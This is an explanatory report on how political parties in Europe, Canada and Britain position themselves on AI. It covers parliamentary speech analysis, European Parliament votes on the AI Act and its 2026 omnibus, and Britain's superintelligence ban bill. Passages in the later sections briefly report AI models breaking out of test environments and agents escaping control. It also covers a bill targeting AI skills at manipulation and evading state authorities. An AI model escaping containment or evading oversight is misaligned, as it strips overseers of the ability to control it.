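Few parties have formed around AI, so its place in politics depends mostly on how existing parties treat it. At first they said little about it. *AI governance in the spotlight* (2025), by Morosoli, Kieslich and colleagues, examined every party's manifesto for the Dutch election of November 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out. It found that most parties put little emphasis on AI and that their proposals mostly responded to things that had already gone wrong. In one notorious Dutch case, the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of risk-scoring software, and the government had resigned over it in 2021.

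Goldmann and Weissenbach found a similar lack of interest in the European Parliament election of June 2024. They compared manifestos from the main European parties and national parties in Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Poland, and interviewed members of the Parliament. Parties that did write about AI already differed by family, with the left concentrating on regulation and effects on society and the right on economic opportunity. Manifestos have probably changed since then. The Dutch research institute Waag Futurelab read those of twelve parties for the 2025 general election and reported in *Dutch elections 2025* that digital topics, including AI, were becoming more important on the political agenda.

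The fullest comparison of what party families say about AI uses speeches in parliament, which members give regularly, whereas parties publish manifestos only every few years.

### How Chueri and Törnberg measured party speech

Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches that members and ministers gave in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The parliaments include those of the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and Kenya. Where a parliament has two chambers, the speeches come from full sittings of the lower one. They chose countries whose records they could recover speech by speech, so the 33 are not a random sample.

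An initial search for words connected with AI and automation in each language produced 19,411 speeches. The search was kept broad to avoid missing relevant speeches, since irrelevant ones could be discarded later. Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro then identified 5,317 speeches that linked AI to work. Of these, 3,076 made the link directly, for example by discussing wages or the monitoring of staff, and the rest made it more loosely, for example through productivity.

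The model also recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat to work, an opportunity, or both, and what the speaker wanted done about it. It received the text of the speech but not the speaker's party. Chueri and Törnberg defined four responses:

- Enablement and investment covers public money, infrastructure and other help for adopting AI.
- Regulation and restriction covers safeguards, a say for workers, bans, and taxes meant to discourage companies from replacing people.
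- Training covers reskilling and education.
- Compensation covers income support, redistribution and shorter working hours.

People hand-coded 728 speeches to check the model. On the main set of 538, the lead coder and the model agreed in 97.8 per cent of cases on whether a speech was about AI and work. A second coder coded 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, and agreement fell to 85.8 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.95 for the main set and 0.68 for the difficult one. The model did nearly as well at labelling threats, opportunities and responses. Coding errors are therefore unlikely to explain the large gaps between party families, but they could easily explain gaps of a few points.

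Simple counts would mislead, because countries differ. Speakers in Spain were more inclined than most to describe AI as a threat, so a party family with many Spanish speeches would look gloomier than it is. Chueri and Törnberg therefore estimated the probability p that a speech contains a given view, such as a threat:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + year + family + country + party

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. The term a is a common starting point, and the other terms raise or lower the odds. The country term accounts for national differences, such as Spain's general pessimism, and the party term accounts for the habits of individual parties, such as having one member who often talks about robots. The model also pulls the estimates for countries and parties with few speeches towards the average, so a party that mentioned AI three times can't distort the result. The family term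 measures how much more likely a radical left party is to call AI a threat than, say, a conservative one, after allowing for the year and the country.

### How much parties talk about AI

Speeches that mentioned AI or related technology rose from 1.06 per cent of the total in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in the first four months of 2026. The share of these that dealt with work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 per cent. Speeches on AI and work therefore roughly trebled as a share of the total, from about one in 520 to one in 175, but were still a very small part of what parliaments discussed. Taiwan and Singapore gave the subject the most attention, and leaving them out didn't change the main findings about parties.

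Liberal parties talked about AI and work the most, and green and radical left parties the least, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The radical left was therefore not much of an issue entrepreneur here, because although it held the unusual position, as a family it did not talk about AI and work more than its rivals did.

### Threat or opportunity

Party families differed far more in what they said about AI than in how often they mentioned it. The percentages below are estimates for speeches that expressed a clear view of AI. They can add up to more than 100 because a speaker can describe AI as both a threat and an opportunity.

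| Party family | View of AI's effect on work | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about 90%, opportunity in under a third | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | Threat more often than opportunity | Regulation and enablement about equally |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Enablement and investment |
| Christian democrats, liberals, conservatives | Opportunity in 80–86%, threat in about a third | Enablement and investment |
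| Radical right | Close to the mainstream right, with threat slightly more common | Enablement and investment |

Social democrats ended up in the middle because in some speeches they described a danger to workers and asked for rules, while in others they talked about modernisation and asked for investment. Chueri and Törnberg compare this with social democrats' response to earlier economic change, which was to accept it, manage the transition and regulate only the worst effects. So the party family that grew out of the labour movement is not the one that has most opposed AI on workers' behalf.

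This order follows the left–right dimension more closely than the GAL–TAN one, because the radical left is the most critical family and the radical right is next to conservatives and liberals. But speeches about work tend to bring out economic disagreements, and the order might be different in speeches about surveillance or deepfakes.

The parties that usually govern mostly favour AI, and the opposition comes mainly from the economic left, as with European integration in the 1980s.

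### What parties want done

Enablement and investment made up 55.2 per cent of the responses that speakers mentioned. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8 per cent, training 20.6 per cent and compensation 2.3 per cent. These are raw totals, so they partly reflect which parties spoke most often. Training was about equally popular in every party family, probably because a minister can present it as a way to speed up adoption and a trade unionist as protection for staff.

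The broad labels cover quite different demands. Chueri and Törnberg used software to group short summaries of the speeches by topic, and then named the groups themselves. Among speeches that described a threat, 53.1 per cent of the content was about lost jobs and income, and 19.5 per cent was about control over workers. But another 14.8 per cent was about falling behind in the AI economy, which is a reason to adopt AI faster. Some of the "threat" speeches therefore came from politicians who were not hostile to the technology.

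Regulation covered several topics. The largest was copyright and the protection of creative workers and the media, at 36.1 per cent. Rules compatible with innovation, which many business-friendly parties could support, made up 23.7 per cent. Software that manages staff, along with platform work and human oversight, made up only 13.0 per cent. Support for AI included a good deal of public investment and help for public services, so a social democrat could favour it without favouring a smaller state.

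Much research on technology and politics assumes that parties will argue over how to compensate people who lose their jobs, but the topic analysis counted only 125 mentions of compensation. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that too few people have suffered lasting losses so far to form a constituency. Parties may be starting to discuss the issue more. By November 2026 Germany's digital minister, the Christian Democrat Karsten Wildberger, had come out in favour of a tax on revenue generated with AI, according to Presse Augsburg's *Heil sieht KI als Möglichkeit zur Finanzierung der Sozialsysteme*. In the same report Hubertus Heil, a former labour minister who was running for the Social Democratic leadership, said that AI would have to help pay for the welfare state. Both men belong to parties that regularly govern, not to the radical left.

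### Government and opposition

Governing parties' more favourable view of AI carried over to their policy preferences. Holding party family, country and year constant, Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were somewhat more likely than opposition parties to discuss AI and work, and to favour policies that enable AI. Opposition parties leaned towards regulation. The two groups hardly differed on training.

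This gap was smaller than the one between the radical left and the rest. It also doesn't prove that taking office changes what a party says, because parties comfortable with business and technology may be more likely to win office.

### Why the radical right does not speak for workers who fear AI

Radical right parties described AI as an opportunity about as often as conservatives did, even though their voters could be expected to push them towards warning about it. Research on automation has repeatedly found that workers whose jobs machines could take over are more likely to support the radical right, and *How does AI occupational exposure impact workers' political behaviour?* reports a similar link for exposure to AI in 26 European countries. Warnings could be expected especially from radical right parties in opposition, since most parties lean towards warning about AI when they are out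 of government.

Chueri and Törnberg think radical right parties' positions on AI follow from what they already talk about. National strength, sovereignty and the danger of falling behind other countries lead easily to a demand for more AI, while works councils and union rights fit much less well with these themes. These parties can also win the votes of anxious workers by blaming immigrants or the elite, without mentioning technology.

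Germany's AfD (Alternative for Germany) has followed this pattern since the study's data end. In June 2026 one of its motions called for a national effort to put Germany at the top of the digital world, according to the Bundestag's *Anträge zur Künstlichen Intelligenz werden beraten* (2026). The motion tied AI to the party's existing causes by proposing to return to nuclear power, end the coal phase-out and lift sanctions on Russia, all to provide cheap electricity. It also demanded that the EU cut its bureaucracy by at least 80 per cent or, failing that, that a new organisation secure Germany's access to the single market. A second motion called for a European AI project under German leadership, modelled on the aircraft maker Airbus, and for a block on sales of key technology firms to investors from outside Europe.

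In September the AfD proposed using drones, ground sensors and AI video systems to detect suspicious movements at the border (Bundestag, *Forderung nach Einführung eines KI-Grenzschutzes*, 2026). Two months later a Christian Democrat minister, Karin Prien, suggested a tax on companies' profits from AI. The AfD's deputy leader replied in a press release that more taxes would scare off investors (AfD, *Sven Tritschler*, 2026).

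Radical right voters may not share their parties' enthusiasm for AI. Chueri and Törnberg note that visible job losses could give these parties a reason to change their position. They would then need someone to blame, and foreign technology companies would suit a nationalist party better than employers at home. For now, workers who fear AI and vote for the radical right mostly do so for other reasons, and few parties outside the left represent that fear.

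### Beyond work, and after April 2026

The speeches leave out the positions parties take in committees, coalition talks and votes on laws. The coding covered only AI's effects on work, so it can't show what party families think about catastrophic risk, children's safety or data centres in residential areas. The radical left's criticism, for instance, goes well beyond jobs. In *AI, Democracy, and the Question of Power* (2026), the European Left, a party that unites many of Europe's radical left parties, objected to OpenAI's contract with the US Department of Defense.

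The data also end five months before the warnings of September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies agreed that development should slow down. When asked whether AI posed an existential risk, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, did not answer directly. "We take all the risks seriously," he said, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). The same day, he announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in LawZero, a non-profit run by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to develop safer AI.

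Later that month, the Bundestag debated the wider danger at the Greens' request, after AI models had broken out of test environments. According to dpa's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag*, the Greens' co-leader Franziska Brantner wanted stronger oversight and liability rules but also warned that a country without the technology would stay dependent. Thomas Jarzombek, for the Christian Democrats, wanted to make it easier to start AI companies and also called for global safety standards. The Social Democrat Karl Lauterbach wanted to slow the development of new models because he expected AI to do most AI development within two years. Sonja Lemke, for the Left party, asked for payment for authors whose work trains AI. Tobias Ebenberger of the AfD said nobody could want a superintelligence that had escaped control.

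The AfD is far from the Greens on jobs, but on this danger its speaker agreed with them about what to avoid. This is typical of a valence issue, where parties share a goal, in this case safety, and disagree about what to give up for it. The Greens have gone furthest in saying what they would do. In November they proposed binding rules for systems that improve themselves or other AI, ways to shut such systems down in an emergency, and liability for executives, according to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026). But the leadership's draft resolution for the party's December congress also praised AI's benefits for the economy and daily life, while asking for democratic control and strict safety standards, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Grüne beschäftigen sich mit der Nutzung von KI* (2026).

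### The Canadian NDP

Canada's New Democratic Party (NDP), a left-wing party that has governed several provinces, has gone further than most established parties in making criticism of AI one of its main themes. After the party did very badly in the 2025 federal election, the political scientist Dónal Gill urged it to make opposition to AI central to its programme, in Canadian Dimension's *Opposition to AI is a key path to renewal for the NDP*. He wanted it to question whether Canada should pursue AI at all, as well as how to regulate it. Hobolt and de Vries expect parties like the NDP, which has just lost heavily and has never held national office, to try new issues.

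Avi Lewis, a documentary maker and activist, ran for the NDP leadership on a plan that was close to Gill's advice but more moderate. In his campaign's *Dignified Work in a Digital Age*, he promised to pause new AI data centres, let anyone using federal services speak to a human, and make companies get creators' consent before training AI on their work. He accepted small-scale machine learning, for example in cancer research, and criticized the products of large companies. Alongside these restrictions, the plan offered compensation by raising unemployment insurance to 75 per cent of previous earnings, although the increase was for all unemployed workers, not only those who lost jobs to AI. According to Unpublished's *AI, a live issue in NDP leadership race, takes centre stage*, his rivals Heather McPherson and Rob Ashton made a narrower proposal to ban landlords from using AI tools to manipulate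 rents.

Avi Lewis won the NDP leadership with 56 per cent of the vote and took over a party with six seats in the House of Commons (Al Mallees, 2026, *Avi Lewis Takes Helm of Canada's NDP*). One of his first moves in Ottawa was to push for a ban on surveillance pricing, in which companies use personal data to charge some customers more. His example was a parent with a sick baby who pays more for a thermometer because of their search history (Baxter, 2026, *NDP pushing for ban on AI surveillance pricing*). The choice was shrewd because it turned a complaint about AI into one about the cost of living, Lewis's main subject.

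In June 2026 the Liberal government announced a strategy with at least $2 billion for AI and a target of up to 250,000 jobs by 2031, which made it easy for the NDP to stand out. Lewis said the strategy might as well be called "All in for AI". Western Standard's *Conservatives, NDP criticize Carney's AI strategy* reports that the Conservatives criticised it too, but mainly for lacking detail on privacy and security and for job forecasts they did not believe. The Conservatives were questioning the government's competence, while the NDP wanted strong regulation before any further expansion.

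Public opinion gives the NDP some grounds for hope. NDTV Profit's *Carney's Push To Build Canadian Data Centers Is Running Into Backlash* reported an Angus Reid poll in which 68 per cent of Canadians said they would oppose a large AI data centre near their home. Gill hopes the party can draw on more than local opposition. In a second article, Canadian Dimension's *Carney's AI dream betrays Havel's warning*, he argued that the NDP could win back working-class voters from the right by treating AI as a threat to human dignity, above all in schools. The radical right does not address these voters' fears. Gill's plan would also take the argument beyond economics, and he expected some conservatives to join in.

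The NDP's provincial branches show how holding office can change a party's position. In Saskatchewan, where the NDP is in opposition, it called in September 2026 for a moratorium on large data centres, according to Global News' *Locals 'denied a say' in Saskatchewan AI data centres*. In British Columbia, where it governed, Premier David Eby called himself an optimist about AI and campaigned for re-election in October on water-efficiency standards and limits on the power that data centres may use. The BC Greens wanted to halt construction until an audit and new rules were in place, as The Canadian Press' *BC Greens say public must have a say* (2026) reported. But Manitoba's NDP premier, Wab Kinew, blocked a data centre outside Winnipeg, so holding office doesn't always have this effect.

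The NDP's biggest problem may be that other parties can make the same promise. Nova Scotia's new Liberal leader, Becky Druhan, demanded a pause on a data centre that Anthropic has agreed to lease, although the federal Liberals support the project. In the Global News article *Pause on Cape Breton AI data centre needed*, the political scientist Alex Marland said that politicians probably gain more from standing up to AI than from promoting it. If he is right, the NDP will have to persuade voters that it would keep the promise in office, which is harder because of British Columbia.

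## How the European Parliament's groups voted on AI

A politician can welcome AI and warn about it in the same speech, but a vote on a law allows only yes, no or abstain. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) have voted on the EU's main law on AI at four main stages since 2023, twice to adopt a negotiating position and twice to approve a final text. The Parliament publishes how each member voted.

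MEPs sit in eight political groups with allies from other countries. *Analysing political dynamics in the new European Parliament* (Papakostas, Blavoukos and Matsoukas, 2026) gives the groups' sizes in July 2025. The European People's Party (EPP), made up of Christian democrats and other centre-right parties, had 188 members. The Socialists and Democrats (S&D) had 136, the liberals of Renew Europe 75, the Greens and their regionalist allies (Greens/EFA) 53, and The Left 46. Three groups sit to the right of the EPP: the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR, 79), whose biggest parties are Italy's Fratelli d'Italia and Poland's PiS; Patriots for Europe (85), led by France's National Rally; and Europe of Sovereign Nations (ESN, 27), which is mostly Germany's AfD. The EPP, S&D and Renew pass most laws together, often with the Greens. Groups can't enforce discipline as strictly as most national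 parties do.

### The AI Act, 2023 and 2024

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets safety and transparency requirements for those it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and policing. On 14 June 2023 MEPs adopted their position for negotiations with the national governments. Its main points included a full ban on AI for biometric surveillance, which means tracking people by their faces or bodies, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act* on HowTheyVote.eu, a website that compiles the Parliament's records. On 13 March 2024 MEPs approved the version agreed with the governments. By then limits on police use of biometric identification had replaced the full ban, according to a second HowTheyVote.eu page with the same title.

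The table gives each group's votes for and against, and its abstentions. The last column shows the vote of 16 June 2026 on the "omnibus", a law that delayed parts of the Act.

| Group | Position, June 2023 | Final Act, March 2024 | Omnibus, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 14–2–20 | 4–21–4 | 8–31–2 |
| Greens/EFA | 65–0–1 | 58–6–0 | 35–2–9 |
| S&D | 126–2–1 | 129–0–1 | 114–4–11 |
| Renew | 85–1–7 | 80–2–7 | 57–0–11 |
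| EPP | 131–6–11 | 153–1–4 | 167–0–1 |
| ECR | 37–8–16 | 38–8–13 | 13–0–62 |
| Identity and Democracy | 17–3–29 | 41–1–11 | (dissolved) |
| Patriots for Europe | (not yet formed) | (not yet formed) | 20–6–51 |
| ESN | (not yet formed) | (not yet formed) | 0–0–22 |
| Non-attached | 24–6–8 | 20–7–9 | 9–14–5 |
| **Total** | **499–28–93** | **523–46–49** | **423–57–174** |

Between the first two votes, support hardly changed in the centre but fell from 39 to 14 per cent in The Left, where most members went from abstaining to voting against. In Identity and Democracy, the radical-right group to which the National Rally then belonged, support rose from 35 to 77 per cent. The weaker limits on police surveillance probably explain much of this, since they would put off civil libertarians and reassure parties that want stronger policing.

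In 2024 most radical right MEPs voted for the world's most extensive AI law, and two years later most of their successors did not vote for a law that loosened it. The radical right parties probably had no settled position on AI regulation.

### The omnibus of 2026

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, when the standards companies needed to comply with the AI Act were not ready. The omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for free-standing systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products as a safety component. *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (McGinley, 2026) also describes an exemption for machinery, over which the negotiators had argued until late. The law added one new prohibition, on AI that makes sexual images of real people without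 their consent or images of child sexual abuse. A scandal over such images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, prompted this ban.

On 26 March 2026, MEPs adopted their negotiating position on the omnibus by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Their negotiators reached a deal with the governments on 7 May. When MEPs voted on the deal on 16 June, support fell to 423. Votes against rose only to 57, but abstentions rose to 174, more than three-quarters of them from the three groups to the right of the EPP.

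Political scientists measure how united a group is with the agreement index. Let N be the number of a group's members who voted, counting abstentions, and L the largest of its three blocs (for, against, abstaining). The index is then

A = (L − (N − L) / 2) / N

It equals 1 when everyone votes the same way and 0 when the group splits evenly into thirds. A group split in half between two options gets 0.25.

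HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives the S&D's votes on the omnibus as 114 for, 4 against and 11 abstaining. So N is 129, L is 114, and the other 15 members count for half, or 7.5. The index is (114 − 7.5) / 129 = 106.5 / 129, or 0.83. The same calculation for every group and the three votes in the earlier table gives these results:

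| Group | June 2023 | March 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Greens/EFA | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| S&D | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Renew | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| EPP | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| ECR | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Identity and Democracy | 0.39 | 0.66 | – |
| Patriots for Europe | – | – | 0.49 |
| ESN | – | – | 1.00 |

The EPP became more united with each of these votes and the Greens less united, as the question changed from how strict the rules should be to how far to relax them. The index measures how united a group was, regardless of how it voted. The ESN got a perfect score because all 22 of its voting members abstained, and the EPP got 0.99 because all but one of its 168 voted yes.

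### Opposite reasons for withholding support

The groups' speakers explained their positions in the debate on 15 June. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, the Polish MEP Piotr Müller said the ECR would abstain because the omnibus did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development. The Patriots and the ESN also thought it did not go far enough. The Greens and The Left, by contrast, thought there had been no need to reopen the AI Act and that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", although they welcomed the ban on sexual images.

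The law's supporters took positions in between. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish EPP member who led the work in the internal market committee, told entrepreneurs that the Parliament was pausing the Act and cutting bureaucracy so that technology companies would stay in Europe, according to 24 Chasa's *Изкуствен интелект*. Her fellow negotiator Michael McNamara of Renew stressed legal certainty and said the Act's structure would remain (InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026)). The Austrian conservative Lukas Mandl cited a recent American decision to bar foreigners from one of Anthropic's most powerful systems as a warning against depending on others (EVP-Pressedienst's *Kircher/Mandl* (2026)). He thought the AI Act had set limits well but had not done enough to create opportunities.

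Support for the omnibus was therefore high in the centre and low at both ends, the same inverted U found in research on European integration. When the French Communists and the Front National opposed an EU treaty, both objected to the transfer of powers, and a No vote gave both what they wanted. But no outcome on the omnibus could have satisfied both ends. If the Parliament had rejected it, the high-risk duties would have started in August as planned, which would have pleased The Left and been the worst result for the right.

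This probably explains why the right abstained and The Left voted against. An ECR member who abstained could complain about the law and still see it pass. The Patriots moved to reject the deal but lost by 468 votes to 135, with 51 abstentions. Only 57 MEPs then voted against the deal itself, so at least 78 of those who had backed the motion did not do so. The ban on sexual images may have helped change their minds, since few politicians want to explain a vote against it.

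The omnibus vote, however, closely matches the groups' views on the EU. Papakostas and colleagues compared how differently each pair of groups voted in 221 recorded votes, from July 2024 to July 2025, with how far apart experts place them on European integration and on the left–right scale. Differences in voting correlated much more strongly with distance on integration (0.82) than with distance on the left–right scale (0.56). For the omnibus, the correlation between a group's integration score and the share of its members who voted in favour is about 0.94. Eight groups are too few to rely much on the exact figure, but the four most pro-European groups gave the omnibus 76 to 99 per cent support, and the other four gave it no more than 26 per cent.

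MEPs did not necessarily see the omnibus as a question about European powers, since nobody in the reported debate argued that AI rules should return to the member states. The pro-European groups also negotiate most laws, and they usually vote for what they have negotiated. At this final stage, being part of the governing majority probably affected a group's vote as much as its view of AI did. Before the deal, the conflict had looked more like an ordinary economic one. MLex's *EU lawmakers' political priorities take shape in AI Act amendments* described a clear divide between right and left in the changes to the omnibus that members had proposed earlier in the year.

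### The French delegations

Unlike most of their colleagues, most French members abstained on the omnibus. Of the 73 who took part, 57 abstained, 9 voted against and 7 voted for. In March 2024, 65 of 73 French members had voted for the AI Act. Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus* reports that the French members of Renew and the French Socialists largely abstained, although their groups backed the deal, and that some of the French Socialists voted against it. Across all countries, 11 Renew members abstained and none voted against.

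Much of the French abstention followed group lines. The EPP, S&D, Renew and the Greens had 32 abstentions in total across all countries, so at least 25 of the 57 French abstainers sat elsewhere. The Left and the non-attached members had only 7 abstentions, so at least 18 of the French abstainers came from the three groups on the right, where most members abstained. The real number is probably higher, because the National Rally is the largest party in the Patriots. The French vote looks so unusual partly because France elected so many radical right members in 2024.

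In the Parliament as a whole, members' political group was a better guide to their vote than their country. The agreement index averages 0.76 across the eight groups and 0.58 across ten of the larger national delegations. Germany scores 0.60, France 0.67 and Italy, where 36 members voted for and 32 abstained, only 0.25. In the Italian and Polish delegations, which include the ECR's two biggest parties, 44 and 40 per cent of members abstained.

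But nationality, or something close to it, does seem to have mattered to the French Renew and Socialist members, who are rivals at home but broke with their own groups in the same direction. French industry, the French government's view of the negotiations, or domestic politics less than a year before a presidential election could explain this. Papakostas and colleagues note that members from one country sometimes converge across party lines. Czechia may be an example in the other direction. Its members voted 17 to 0 for the omnibus, with 2 abstentions, even though its largest party in the Parliament, ANO, sits with the Patriots. Some of the Patriots' 20 votes in favour must therefore have been Czech.

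National splits like these make it harder for an issue to become a European divide, because voters in Lyon and Munich who support sister parties see those parties vote differently. Sister parties also differed over European integration for a long time, but a cleavage still formed within each country.

### What the recorded votes hide

Roll-call votes, which record how each MEP voted, give a fuller record than they once did. Carrubba et al. (2004) found that the groups hid most of their legislative votes from the public. Since a rule change in 2009, MEPs have had to vote by roll call on the final version of every law. Researchers who compared votes before and after the change concluded that earlier studies had made the groups look less united than they were, because groups had tended to request roll calls on divisive matters.

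Most of the arguing still happens before the final vote. Bressanelli et al. studied deals that negotiators struck early with the governments, before the Parliament's formal vote, and found that these deals made only the centrist groups more united. Leaders of those groups have staked their reputations on the deal and press their members to support it. In June, the majority's support for the compromise meant that the ECR's amendments never came to a vote, so there is no roll call showing how many members of the EPP or Renew would have supported them. Renew's speakers also thought the omnibus should have gone further, but 84 per cent of the group voted for it.

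A vote on a whole law also combines issues that members might have decided separately. A member who opposed the delay but wanted the ban on sexual images had to cast a single vote on both. The Greens and The Left made nearly the same complaints about the omnibus, yet 76 per cent of the Greens voted for it and 76 per cent of The Left voted against it.

Abstentions are the hardest votes to interpret, because a Polish conservative who wanted fewer rules and a French Socialist both count as neutral when they abstain. Absences can be even harder to interpret, since the 64 members who did not vote on 16 June may have been ill, travelling or avoiding the question. Papakostas and colleagues score both absence and abstention as zero, so a group whose members stayed away can look the same as one that chose not to take sides.

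## Britain: backbenchers first, then the prime minister

Members of the European Parliament have been voting on a general AI law since 2023. Britain has no such law, so its parties have shown their positions mainly in speeches, letters and promises. On 4 December 2026 the Westminster news site PoliticsHome published an article headed *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* On catastrophic risk, the clearest divide so far is between ministers and backbenchers, the legislators who hold no government or party office. In September, backbenchers from several parties asked for a ban on superintelligence, and the government refused. Eleven weeks later the prime minister gave MPs much the same warning as the backbenchers had.

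### The promise of binding rules

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The Conservatives had never gone that far in office. Rishi Sunak's government hosted the Bletchley summit but left existing regulators to oversee AI, each in its own field.

After Labour won, no such law appeared. In January 2025 Keir Starmer's government adopted a plan by the venture capitalist Matt Clifford for AI growth zones and more computing power. Towler's *The Question the Machine Asks* cites the defence think tank RUSI, which read the plan as a deliberate turn from safety to growth. That November a minister told the House of Lords that the government could not confirm when an AI bill might come (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025)). Ministers later said they preferred "context-specific regulation",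 which was close to Sunak's approach.

Frank Hansen, writing in the left-wing magazine Chartist, blames American technology companies for the change and points to the technology deal Starmer signed with Donald Trump. The companies probably did influence it, but Labour had also made economic growth its first priority, and few voters were asking about AI.

Britain therefore has a well-funded AI Security Institute with no legal power over the companies it studies. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions (LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*).

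### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

ControlAI began with individual MPs and peers rather than party leaders. Its supporters used parliamentary time that the government does not control. In December 2025 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs can't vote on the subject (Parallel Parliament (2025)). On 8 January the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax called superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity, and cited a warning by the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about AI systems that might evade human control.

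Three weeks later the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked ministers to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence, and thanked ControlAI for its support. So did Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, who noted that this was the Lords' second debate on the subject within a month (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)). Peers are well placed to take up an unfamiliar subject because they never face an election and their party leaders have little power over them.

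Ministers did not dismiss any of this, but they declined to commit to a moratorium or a law. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, had already written in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously".

By the summer of 2026, more than 125 MPs and peers had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, according to the Labour MP Alex Sobel in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. They make up fewer than one in ten members of the two houses, but they include Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party (SNP) politicians, so no party can easily attack the campaign as a rival's project.

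### What Sobel's bill would prohibit

Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped ControlAI write the bill that Sobel introduced on 8 September (ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*). The bill defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the state's authorities, which the published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, lists as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. A program that outperformed every living mathematician would be legal unless it could also endanger national security by getting round those authorities.

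A ban that applied only once such a system existed would come too late, so much of the draft deals with "precursors":

- **Resources**, above all computing power. Large suppliers would have to keep a register of their customers and how much each one uses.
- **Skills**, such as breaking into computers, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing weapons without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against making their systems materially better at these.
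- **Accelerants**, meaning automated AI research, in which AI systems shape the aims or methods of the work without a person's approval at each stage. Anyone who pursued this intentionally would commit an offence.

Good intentions would be no defence. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could face a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would normally order the destruction of the model.

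Miotti wants a ban to leave the rest of AI alone, but the draft would probably affect some of it. AI companies already use AI to build their next models, and some of that work could become criminal in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. A company that improved an AI system's ability to find security flaws, which defenders also need, would have to show that it had not been reckless. This broad scope makes the ban harder to evade, but also much harder for a government that wants AI investment to accept.

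Sobel conceded that the bill might not deliver an international agreement on its own, but thought it would make the government reckon with the threat. He had earlier proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to include a "kill switch", a power to shut down dangerous AI systems or data centres in an emergency. Members of the Lords took up the idea, but the government rejected it, saying Britain can't "simply turn AI off" while other countries keep it running (Mondaq).

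### The letter, the refusal and 13 November

According to Stan, the MPs and peers who wrote to Burnham on 11 September in support of the bill included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service, John McDonnell from Labour's left and the Conservative Zac Goldsmith. They wanted him to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to build a "coalition of the willing" against superintelligence. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that this moved the subject out of technology policy, and that governments accept higher economic costs once they see a threat to security.

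The government set out its position the day before Sobel introduced the bill. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that existing security practice would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's breakouts by AI agents. He offered £115 million for work on AI biosecurity and on responding to incidents involving AI agents, and said he would consider whether cybersecurity rules needed strengthening. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers were still exploring narrower measures on national security.

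At Labour's autumn conference Narayan, by now in the Cabinet, made another argument: Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build one and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains on their work without a licence, but that falls far short of a criminal ban. Narayan's argument is also hard to reconcile with his statement about three weeks earlier that he wanted Britain to develop the most advanced AI.

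The Commons had scheduled the bill's second reading, its first debate on the principle, for Friday 13 November, but that debate does not seem to have taken place. MPs debate private members' bills on only a few Fridays a year, and bills like Sobel's wait behind those of MPs who won a ballot for the time. A single MP can block any bill the House has not reached by mid-afternoon by shouting "object". On 19 November Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, opened a debate that *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI.

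### Burnham's warning

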